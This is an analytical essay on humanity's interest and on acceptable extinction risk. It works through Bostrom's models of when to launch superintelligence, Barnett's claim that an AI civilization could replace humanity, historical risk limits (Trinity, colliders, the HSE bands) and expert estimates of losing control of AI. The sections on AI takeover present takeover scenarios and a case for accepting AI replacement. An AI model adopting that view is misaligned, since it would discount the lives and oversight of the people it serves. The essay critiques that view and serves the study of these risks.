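Even if every country's views are consistent, majorities can accept each of two reasons for a ban while a majority rejects the ban itself. A parliament or a board can notice this inconsistency and fix it, because it has rules for revisiting its decisions. Humanity has no such rules, and no meeting, budget or procedure for deciding what it believes. Eight billion people are warming the climate together, but nobody decided that humanity should do it. The United Nations might count as a group agent, but its members are governments.

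So humanity is not organised enough at present to be a group agent, and it has no will of its own that an authority could carry out. All four readings remain possible, because none of them requires humanity to have a will. Even a newborn baby has interests, though she can't carry out a plan. The total, the shared interest and the interests of all generations belong to individual people. Humanity can have the final value Frick describes without having a will, just as the Sphinx can be valuable without having one.

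### A bet on everyone's life

Somebody may soon have to decide how large a risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for the benefits of superintelligence, and the readings give very different answers.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the interests of people alive today and deliberately leaves out future generations. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because about 170,000 people die every day, so doing nothing is not safe either.

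His simplest model has two options, launch now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

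(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If medicine only raised the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good, it would be 67 percent.

The arithmetic is right, but it oddly treats a chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of the same share of people. Bostrom allows in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. As one critic saw, this implies that a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people, or 7.76 billion, could still increase the total years of life. If the other 240 million lived 1,400 years each, they would have 336 billion years between them, compared with 320 billion for all eight billion of us now.

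Hardly anyone would call that humanity's interest. It is not a shared interest if the survivors are known in advance, for instance because they own the company. It might count as one if a fair lottery picked them, since each person could then expect 42 years instead of 40. But if we count all generations, or value humanity for its own sake, the certain death of 97 percent of people is far better than a 97 percent chance of extinction, because the 240 million survivors could continue the species.

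The total and the shared interest also come apart in milder cases. Suppose that superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life and carry a 30 percent risk of killing us all:

| | Expected years without it | Expected years with it | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old man | 5 | 17.5 | 80% |
| Average person | 40 | 42 | 33% |
| Child | 80 | 70 | 20% |

Launching gives the better total, but the child loses ten years. Bostrom recognises this conflict and writes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. He adds that a grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but thinks such concerns roughly cancel out because younger people also care about their parents and grandparents.

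### How long to wait

In practice the choice is not between now and never. A delay gives researchers time to make the launch safer, though people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom models this with a yearly death rate of *m*₀ before launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and *m*₁ after it (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate *r*. The wait that gives living people the most expected years is

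*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Rearranging it gives the level of risk at which more waiting stops being worthwhile, (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The waits below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column applies the rearranged formula:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Launch once the risk is down to |
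|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | none | 97% |
| 1% | none | none | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Bostrom's main result is that the waits are mostly short. The last column is more alarming, because it shows that launching is optimal in the model at a much higher risk when safety research is slow. Waiting achieves so little in that case that there is less reason to delay. This makes sense for a dying patient whose surgeon isn't improving, but it is a perverse policy for the world, since a society could raise the risk it may take by neglecting safety research.

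The results also vary widely with the assumptions. For a risk that starts at 50 percent and shrinks by 1 percent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people care 3 percent less about each further year into the future, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait returns to zero. If, on top of that, extra years matter less to people who already have many, it becomes 4.4 years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

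His more elaborate models separate the time before anyone can build such a system from a pause between building it and deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study it directly. So he suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years: "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by driving the work into secret military projects or by creating an enforcement system that turns totalitarian. He does not claim that the models by themselves support any particular policy.

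### Counting future people

A small extension of the simple model, not part of Bostrom's paper, shows how much depends on leaving future people out. Suppose extinction would also destroy *F* trillion years of life that future people would otherwise have had, and that *F* is the same whether or not anyone launches superintelligence. The eight billion people now alive have 0.32 trillion years left without superintelligence and 11.2 trillion with it. Launching now increases the total for all generations if

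(1 − *x*)(11.2 + *F*) > 0.32 + *F*

so the risk has to be below 10.88/(11.2 + *F*).

| *F*, in trillions of years of life | What it could look like | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | future people don't count | 97% |
| 100 | 10 billion people for 10,000 years | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 10 billion people for 100,000 years | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 10 billion people for a million years | 0.1% |

The best delay changes just as much. With a 20 percent risk that shrinks by 10 percent a year, the best wait for living people alone is 8 months. With *F* at 100, it is about 26 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 1.2 percent. In the model, nearly half the people alive today die during those 26 years, so anyone who calls such a delay "in humanity's interest" should say whom they mean by "humanity."

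The extension treats a future without superintelligence as safe, which is an important gap. Suppose something else, such as an engineered plague, had a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, and a successful superintelligence would remove that risk. With *F* at 1,000, the highest risk worth taking would rise from 1.1 to about 6 percent. As *F* grows, the limit approaches 5 percent, because almost all that matters then is which path has the lower chance of extinction. A superintelligence might also make the future much larger or happier, which would raise the limit again.

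Frick's reading gives no limit until somebody decides how many years of human life the survival of humanity is worth. It can also give a different ranking of outcomes from a count of the years lived by all generations. A population of ten billion lasting 100,000 years and a population of one billion lasting a million years add up to the same number of years of life, but someone who wants humanity itself to last has a reason to prefer the second.

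### Objections to the bet

The simplest objection is that the models have only two outcomes, a long good life or a quick death. Critics pointed out that a few powerful people might use superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than dying. In the models, everyone also gets the new medicine, though judging by history, the rich would probably get it first. And there may be other ways to live longer. Bostrom treats this last possibility as a variation on his model. He writes that if we became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years even without superintelligence, waiting 50 years for superintelligence might make sense. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

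In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, objects that Bostrom's paper considers only people alive today, and mostly their well-being rather than what they want. He cares about future generations, and the model gives that concern no weight. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He is also appalled that in some cases the model recommends launching at a 95 percent risk, though the basic version does so only if safety research makes no progress.

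Another critic, in the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a good objection. Suppose a medieval king had a potion with a 10 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 90 percent chance of killing them all. His subjects have perhaps 30 years left each, and the potion offers an average of 140. If the king considers only the total expected years of life for his subjects, he should use it, and we would probably never have been born.

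Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complicated truth, so it is worth finding out what it implies, but that he was not arguing that it is correct and would not endorse it all things considered. He added that voters and governments don't usually give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, or even to living people in other countries. His earlier papers worked out the implications of the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how governments decide.

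That is a fair defence of the calculation, and philosophers often do this sort of thing, but it is less convincing as a defence of the presentation. The paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future people don't count. Häggström calls the paper's explicit restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom say that the recommendations aren't his.

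Häggström's strongest point is that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though he thinks that requiring literally everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Bostrom's own comparison with surgery supports him, because a patient signs a consent form before the operation. In answer to a similar criticism, Bostrom accepted that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and said that the analysis can inform the choice whoever ought to make it. But here there are eight billion patients, and the surgeon can't operate on only the willing ones. Even if the risk is worth taking for the average person, that doesn't entitle anyone to take it on her behalf.

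### Whether machines could carry on instead

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argues that it is a mistake to treat human extinction caused by AI as the loss of everything that would have come after. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build a future, but a superintelligence that did so would still exist and might go on to build a civilization across the galaxy.

Barnett argues against the usual case for delaying AI among effective altruists, who try to do the most good using evidence and calculation. That case is Bostrom's older argument that, because the future is so large, even a small cut in existential risk is worth a long wait. Barnett answers that an impartial utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible regardless of who has it, should not mind whether the lives are human. If AIs would have lives as good as ours, a takeover would kill the people now alive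 but would not destroy the value of the future. He also argues that people now alive have good reason to want AI soon.

Barnett supports this last step with a calculation. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people a year would die during the pause, for a total of 680 million, or about 8.3 percent of the world's population. The pause would save only 1 percent of the population in expectation. Barnett concludes that people who still want to wait are valuing the human species as a category, which he calls speciesist. He compares them to a nationalist who cares more about the survival of the nation than about the people who live in it.

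The calculation favors AI because it assumes that AI would otherwise have saved all 680 million, including those who die in the first week. But the larger argument deserves a serious answer, and it has supporters in the industry. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote the AI researcher Richard Sutton asking "is it so bad?" about a future in which AIs kill us all. They also cite a report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans.

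Yudkowsky and Soares write that they care about minds of any kind and want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. They deny that they are siding with humans for its own sake. They object that a superintelligence built in a hurry might not be conscious, and even a conscious one would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. It would more likely take all the resources for some goal that nobody, human or alien, would find worthwhile.

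Barnett thinks that this sort of claim needs evidence that its supporters rarely provide. An AI civilization could be worth far less than ours or far more, he says, and until we know, we should suspend judgment. How much this uncertainty helps him can be worked out. Let *a* be the value of an AI civilization as a fraction of the human future it replaces. The highest risk worth taking becomes 10.88/(11.2 + (1 − *a*)*F*). With *F* at 1,000, the limits are:

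| Value of the AI civilization | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1.1% |
| half as much as ours | 2.1% |
| 90% as much | 9.8% |
| 99% as much | 51% |
| the same | 97% |

An AI civilization half as good as ours barely changes the answer. The same is true if it is equally likely to be worth as much as ours or nothing. Barnett's argument works only if an AI civilization's expected value is very close to ours, or higher. That is possible if a small chance of a civilization much better than ours makes up for a large chance of a worthless one. But this is a strong claim about the average AI civilization, and suspending judgment does not establish it. His opponents only have to show that AI civilizations would be noticeably worse than ours on average, which is a much weaker claim, but they have not established it either.

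A separate reply is that killing everyone is wrong whatever comes afterwards. Barnett agrees that it would be terrible for the people who died, but he compares it to the way each generation dies and makes room for the next. The comparison leaves out that new generations don't kill the old ones to replace them. Most people also think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which is why a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to get organs for five sick ones. On that view, the 680 million deaths from disease can't be compared by number alone with the deaths of people killed by an AI that a company chose to launch. This reason for delay doesn't depend on species, since it would be just as wrong to wipe out a planet of peaceful aliens. It can't rule out every risk, though. We let people drive even though drivers sometimes kill pedestrians, so the size of the risk still matters.

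Finally, a person can simply admit to preferring humanity. Some of those who answered Barnett said that they value human civilization and would be sorry to see another replace it, however well the other did. Finneron-Burns defends this attitude by drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams. The argument is that it matters to us who makes the music and the discoveries, because we feel kinship with our own kind, even though it may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos. Barnett is right that this preference isn't utilitarian, but he doesn't call it irrational, and most people aren't utilitarians.

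He has a good test of how strong the preference is. In one future, everyone now alive gets another hundred years in a utopia and then dies peacefully, and conscious aliens inherit the Earth. In the other, everyone gets two brutal years and a painful death, but a new set of humans takes over. He suspects that most people would choose the first, and he is surely right. This shows that people care about other things more than the species, though they may still care about it.

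Writers on humanity's value disagree about whether AIs could have it. A sufficiently advanced machine could do everything on Frick's list of what makes humanity special. Ord says his term "humanity" should include any new moral agents we create, and in 2013 Bostrom defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. On these definitions, a takeover by wise and happy machines might not be the end of humanity. Finneron-Burns, however, thinks humanity requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing, so machines could not continue it. A treaty that promised to protect "humanity" without defining it would hide this disagreement.

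### What people say when asked

Philosophers have tended to assume that ordinary people find extinction uniquely terrible. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with about 2,500 people from the British public, the American public and British universities. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit and had participants consider three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers wanted to know whether people saw a bigger gap between the first two outcomes or between the last two.

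If extinction is uniquely bad, the difference between 80 percent of people dying and everyone dying should be greater than the difference between no one dying and 80 percent dying. Fewer than a quarter of the British public said it was when asked the plain version of the question. Most people seem to have compared the number of deaths, as they would if they were judging by the total, and the first difference is 80 percent of the population while the second is only 20 percent.

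Participants answered differently in other versions. When the victims were zebras, nearly half said that losing the last 20 percent was the greater loss. Nearly half also said so when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, which is close to Schell's example. When the researchers told participants that survivors would build a long and wonderful future, about three quarters found extinction uniquely bad. So people do care about the future when someone describes it to them, or when deaths don't distract them from it.

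Both sides can use these results. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, a commenter who doubted that people care much about the distant future cited the answers to the plain question. The sterilisation version gives some support to the critic he was arguing with, who had said that almost any politician would be horrified at the idea of everyone becoming infertile, even if nobody died early. What people say about humanity's interest evidently depends on which parts of it they have in mind. The participants ranked catastrophes, but they did not have to say how large a chance of extinction they would accept in return for a cure for ageing.

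## How much risk to everyone is too much

Almost any activity has some chance of ending humanity, however small, so the severity of a harm alone can't settle whether anyone should act. Premise 3, that the risk is large enough to act on, also needs a limit on probability. Proposed limits run from 97 percent, in the simplest of Bostrom's models, to one chance in ten thousand billion billion a year. Most of that gap comes from differences in the rules people use to set a limit.

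### Expected deaths

The most familiar rule compares expected values, counted here in deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone comes to 820,000 expected deaths. By this rule, a government should choose removing that chance over saving 800,000 people for certain, but choose saving a million for certain over either. The rule sets no fixed limit on risk, so any risk is acceptable if people get enough in return.

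If future people count, a tiny cut in the risk of extinction can outweigh many lives today. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) roughly counted the lives that the destruction of the Earth would prevent. Ten billion people at a time, living 100 years each, for the billion years the planet has left, makes 10^17 lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then be worth 100,000 lives. Suppose a minister could pay for either a hospital certain to save 99,000 people or a scheme with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving the species. By this count, the minister would have to choose the scheme. Anyone with a doomsday theory could make the same case for funding, because nobody can show that the theory has less than one chance in a trillion of being right.

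Bostrom argues that even fairly small cuts in existential risk have enormous expected value. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object that once someone raises an existential risk, however speculative, multiplying its probability by the value at stake makes the human rights of living people look unimportant.

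This is a good objection to acting on one chance in a trillion. At that scale the sum doesn't even clearly favour the scheme, because one of the hospital's patients might grow up to stop a pandemic, and nobody knows which tiny chance is bigger. But it is a poor objection to acting on large probabilities, such as the 1 percent chance Loi and colleagues use as their example. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone comes to 82 million expected deaths among people already alive, so a government could take it very seriously without any view about the far future.

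### Refusing to gamble

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas rejected this sort of weighing altogether. Writing about nuclear war, ecological damage and genetic engineering in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he argued that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never become "a stake in the hazards of action" (quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*). Because this rule covers essence as well as existence, a world of living but permanently enslaved people would break it too.

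Jonas thought nature itself supported the rule. According to Chernilo's *Responsibility* (2017), he started from the fact that every living thing works to stay alive, so its life has value for it. He concluded that existence is objectively better than nothingness, and that human beings, who can look beyond themselves, have a duty to protect it. Many philosophers would object that what living things want doesn't show what ought to exist. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, thinks Jonas never quite established the rational metaphysics he needed. A person can still accept the rule without accepting his reasons for it.

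Jonas wanted people to listen to the gloomier forecast when forecasts differ. Bertrand contrasts this with the precautionary principle in environmental law, which lets governments take provisional measures before the science is certain and adjust them as they learn more. Jonas expected the uncertainty to remain, so for him it was enough that the worst case was possible.

Under a rule against risking humanity's existence, people don't have to agree on whether the risk from superintelligence is 5 percent or 15 percent. But if a superintelligence might prevent a plague that would kill everyone, the rule can't settle whether to build it, because either choice risks humanity's existence. Following the more pessimistic forecast doesn't help, because there is a pessimistic forecast for each choice.

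If the rule applied only to actions, a government that stood by while the plague spread would do nothing wrong, which is hard to believe. A better revision forbids risking humanity for the sake of a gain but permits a risk that averts a greater danger. Under this version, nobody could risk the species for cheaper software, though someone might be allowed to do so to deflect an asteroid. This is sensible, but judging which danger is greater requires probabilities. The rule therefore works best against a company that wants to launch early for profit when waiting would be reasonably safe.

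### From a chemical plant to the planet

Safety regulators put numbers on tolerable risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands. It normally rules out risks in the top band, whatever their benefits. People may tolerate risks in the middle band for the sake of the benefits, if the operator keeps those risks as low as reasonably practicable. Risks in the bottom band are small enough that HSE rarely asks for further reductions.

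For accidents that could kill many people at once, engineers draw a curve that plots the number of deaths, *N*, against how often an activity might kill *N* or more people. HSE fixes one point on the tolerable limit. The chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the case of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was just tolerable. This was a political judgment, as was the 50-death threshold in California's law.

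To extend the limit to everyone, the simplest assumption is that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion as the death toll rises. Fifty deaths once in 5,000 years is an average of 0.01 deaths a year. Keeping that average the same for 8.2 billion deaths gives

0.01 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 1.2 in a trillion a year

HSE never makes this calculation, and there are several reasons to distrust it. The death toll is 164 million times larger than the one ministers considered, and HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Lowering the limit in proportion to the death toll is also a choice. It treats one accident that kills a thousand people as no worse than a thousand accidents that kill one each. If losing everybody is worse than its share of the death toll suggests, the limit should fall faster. If it fell with the square of the death toll,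 it would be about 7 in 10^21 a year, more than 100 million times stricter. The benefits also differ, since superintelligence might offer people several more decades of life, while a chemical plant offers its neighbours jobs and useful products.

The limit also depends on the starting point. Kent began from British guidance on nuclear waste, which treated a risk of killing about five people as unacceptable if it exceeded one in a million a year. Scaling this limit to the six billion people then alive gave him about 1 in 10^15 a year, roughly a thousand times stricter than the figure from Canvey Island.

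HSE's limits for individuals are much more useful here because they can be applied without being extended. For a member of the public who has a risk imposed on her "in the wider interest of society", HSE sets the upper limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. For workers it is 1 in 1,000. If superintelligence had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years, each person would face a risk of about 1 percent a year, 100 times the limit for the public. To meet the public limit, the ten-year risk would have to be below about 1 in 1,000. The 10 percent risk would fail this test even though the test is lenient, since it treats each death as if nobody else died at the same time.

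The individual limits don't prove that a 10 percent risk is too high whatever the benefits. HSE allows for exceptional cases, and it points out that electricity kills people every year and saves many more. But it also says that society regards some risks as unacceptable because their consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood", which is close to Jonas's view.

### Whether the bomb would burn the sky

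In 1942 a small group of physicists in Berkeley was discussing how to build an atomic bomb when Edward Teller asked what the bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which could make more of them fuse, and so on around the world. Horgan, who interviewed the physicist Hans Bethe about the episode, writes in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

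Emil Konopinski and others later did a fuller analysis. Kent finds it convincing, though Konopinski and his colleagues noted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way and wanted further work. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) dates this analysis to 1946, a year after the first test. Bethe, however, remembered the matter as absolutely clear before the test.

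In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he had decided that the project should go ahead only if calculations put the chance of catastrophe below three in a million. Buck reported that they came out slightly below this limit. She also quoted him as saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. This sounds like Jonas, except that Compton apparently would accept a small enough risk.

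The record is unreliable. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, nine times smaller than Buck's. The analysis by Konopinski and his colleagues contains no probability at all, and Kent can't see how anyone could derive one from it. When someone cited Buck's number in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe answered that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as writing that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities" and "is simply impossible". But in 2000 he told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". If Compton made it up, Buck had not misunderstood him. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton seems never to have corrected her.

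Bethe had not always put it so strongly. Time reported that he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". He based his confidence on physics, arguing in an article that the *Bulletin* put online in 2020 that nuclear reactions in the material around a bomb would be less frequent than those inside stars. Even in the Sun, he wrote, the carbon would take several million years to burn up.

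That argument is strong, but the same community of scientists could also be badly wrong. Nielsen compares the nitrogen calculation with Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

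### Colliders and the Moon

The next case began in 1999, when members of the public asked whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State might destroy the Earth. The main worry was a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would turn the nuclei it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the planet. Physicists had convincing theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen, but two groups also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, so such collisions can't often make killer strangelets.

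The group reporting to Brookhaven used the Moon's survival to calculate that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was, on its most cautious assumptions, below about 1 in 10,000, which it said left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the group dropped the phrase and refined its bound to 1 in 100,000. That still allowed for 60,000 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive. The second group used the rate at which stars explode and got a bound of 1 in 50 million. It added that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, but a risk of 1 in 50 million every ten years would give a better than even chance of destroying the Earth over that time.

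Even a 1 in 50 million risk of killing everyone allows for 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, whatever it might teach us about physics. And if people are averse to risk, as most are when the stakes are high, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel for the European physics laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

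Kent's figure of 120 deaths comes from the bound, which is only the largest risk that the evidence from the sky fails to rule out. De Rujula would have a point if the figure were a prediction, but Kent accepts that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. Several physicists, however, had presented the bound as enough reassurance by itself. To test that claim, we have to ask whether we would go ahead if the risk really were that high, and the multiplication is a fair way to do so.

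Kent also considers a popular defence, the "asteroid test". The yearly risk of an asteroid wiping us out is perhaps one in a billion, and some people involved in collider policy suggested that a smaller man-made risk must be acceptable. He compares this to an industry that kills 10,000 people a year without their consent and defends itself by saying that far more die naturally. The comparison is a good one, because the existence of an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one.

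His remedy is to agree on a limit before anyone proposes the experiment, and to include experts with no stake in it. Kent's earlier *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) also argues for a second team to look for flaws in the safety argument.

### Limits that nobody can show they meet

The strictest limits come from counting future people. In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, Tonn (2009) derived an acceptable extinction risk from each of three obligations to later generations, which he called fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options. Every result was at or below 1 in 10^20. Kent's version, which adds the 10^17 future lives to his radiation rule, is stricter still, though he admits it is controversial.

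| Rule | Highest acceptable risk to everyone |
|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million, for the first tests |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion a year |
| Less than one expected death | 1.6 in 10 billion, for the whole experiment |
| British limit for industrial sites, extended | 1.2 in a trillion a year |
| Kent, from radiation rules | 1 in 10^15 a year |
| Tonn | 1 in 10^20 |
| Kent, with future people | 1 in 10^22 a year |

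The limits in the lower half of the table are impractical because hardly any argument about a new technology is reliable enough to establish a risk below one in a trillion. Suppose physicists argue that an experiment is perfectly safe, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious mistake and, if it does, a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. The overall risk is then one in a billion, about 800 times the extended British limit. A limit that low therefore forbids the experiment, as Jonas's rule does, while appearing to leave the question open.

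*Preventing the Next Mass Extinction* argues instead that we meet very strict standards for human extinction risk "by chance, not by design", though it says people still have to develop much of the method for estimating the probabilities. If those standards are anything like Tonn's, the risk from asteroids alone would seem too high to meet them.

### What experts say about AI

The figures for AI are much higher. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, a leading AI safety campaigner, had done calculations like Compton's and found a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He wants every company building superintelligence to calculate a "Compton constant", which he defines in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* as "the probability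 that we will lose control over it". The name is a poor fit, because Compton's own number may not have come from any calculation.

Most published estimates are lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable and reports that many experts think the chance is around that level. It relies partly on a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that the outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" if someone develops AI that outperforms people at every task. Yoshua Bengio said that year that he saw a 20 percent probability of a catastrophic outcome. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to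 25 percent.

Ten percent is more than 30,000 times Compton's reported limit. Even if the experts' estimates were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be about 30 times his limit. So the choice between the rules in the table matters less for AI than it did for colliders. Anyone who believes these estimates and still calls the risk acceptable has to either reject all the limits in the table or argue that the benefits outweigh the risk.

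But the estimates don't all measure the same thing. People might lose control of an AI and regain it a month later, which would count towards Tegmark's constant but would not be an extinction. A civilization-scale disaster could leave most people alive. The survey question was about what would happen *if* someone built AI better than people at everything, so a researcher who thought this was a century away could still answer 50 percent. An estimate also depends on what governments do next. A high estimate may have been right when it was made, even if it led governments to adopt strict rules and nothing went wrong.

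A figure such as Bengio's is an expression of how worried he is, in a form that we can compare with other people's worries. It is not a frequency, because we have no record of superintelligences killing everyone from which to calculate a rate, as an engineer can for valve failures at chemical plants. We trust a weather forecaster if it rains on about a fifth of the days to which she gives a 20 percent chance, but nobody can build up such a record on extinctions.

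That is still worth knowing, since he understands the technology far better than most of us. But the answer depends on whom we ask. Nielsen, who finds the danger plausible himself, notes that well-informed people disagree intensely about it. He thinks that whether someone expects science to discover cheap ways of ending humanity depends heavily on what they have worked on before. A survey of AI researchers therefore measures the opinion of one profession. Another problem with Tegmark's proposal is that the companies would be judging their own project, just as the physicists did. If a company had to publish its reasoning, outsiders could at least criticize it.

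### The sceptics

Loi and colleagues argue that policymakers should stop organising policy around these numbers because the numbers are weak. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but think talk of superintelligence gets far too much attention. Part of their complaint is what they call false precision, in which researchers poll experts about something that has never happened and then treat the answers as if they were the odds of a coin toss.

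They also object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because the public then debates how to make it safe without deciding whether it wants superintelligence at all. They add that the arithmetic favours whatever is easy to count, such as trillions of future lives, and leaves out dignity and justice, even though it looks neutral. They also argue that companies benefit from talking about extinction, because they can look responsible without losing profits and avoid questions about the harm their products do now.

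The confusion over what the estimates measure shows that the first complaint is correct. But it counts against any precise number, including a very low one. Someone who says we can't know the probability is 10 percent can't then assume it is close to zero. The second complaint doesn't apply to the argument for governing superintelligence above the state, because people who want to ban a technology don't think it is inevitable.

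The point about companies is a fair warning about motives, though a self-serving claim can still be true. The warning applies less to a ban on superintelligence, which would cost the leading companies a great deal.

Loi and colleagues' most interesting objection is that the estimates leave out an indirect route to collapse. Violations of human rights might weaken democracy, weak democracies might fail to cooperate, and the world might then be unable to deal with some other threat. They think this route is "comparably plausible" to losing control of an AI, yet gets much less attention. They may be right, and Kasirzadeh's accumulative route gives similar reasons for concern. But "comparably plausible" is itself a judgment of probability, and they offer no survey or calculation to support it. With so little evidence, sceptics have to rely on informed guesses too. Loi and colleagues also accept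 that showing a bias in how people weigh the two risks would take empirical research.

### Acting without an agreed number

People often act sensibly on a risk without agreeing on its probability. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto gave no probability for human extinction, and a family can buy fire insurance without estimating the chance of a fire. In *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, Tonn and Stiefel (2014) describe extinction risk with a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure, and ask what society should do when one or more estimation methods put the risk above the acceptable limit.

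A range of estimates can be enough to judge whether a risk is too high. Suppose one minister puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone within ten years at 0.5 percent, and another puts it at 30 percent. Both figures are far above Compton's limit and also exceed HSE's limit for members of the public. The ministers can therefore agree that the risk is too high, even if they disagree about how much to give up to reduce it.

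If we count only living people, and only deaths, a measure is worth taking when it cuts the risk by more than its own cost in lives divided by 8.2 billion:

| Measure | Cost in lives | Smallest cut in risk that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests that slightly delay a new medicine | 1,000 | 1 in 8.2 million |
| A longer delay | 1 million | 1 in 8,200 |
| A ten-year pause, on Barnett's count | 680 million | 8.3 percentage points |

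The first two figures for lives lost are invented. Both ministers should support the tests, which would be worthwhile even if they removed only a tiny part of the risk either minister sees. Both could also support the longer delay. But the first minister can't support the pause on these terms, because even eliminating the 0.5 percent risk she sees would save only 41 million lives in expectation. The second could support it if he thought it would cut the risk from his estimate of 30 percent to about 20 percent.

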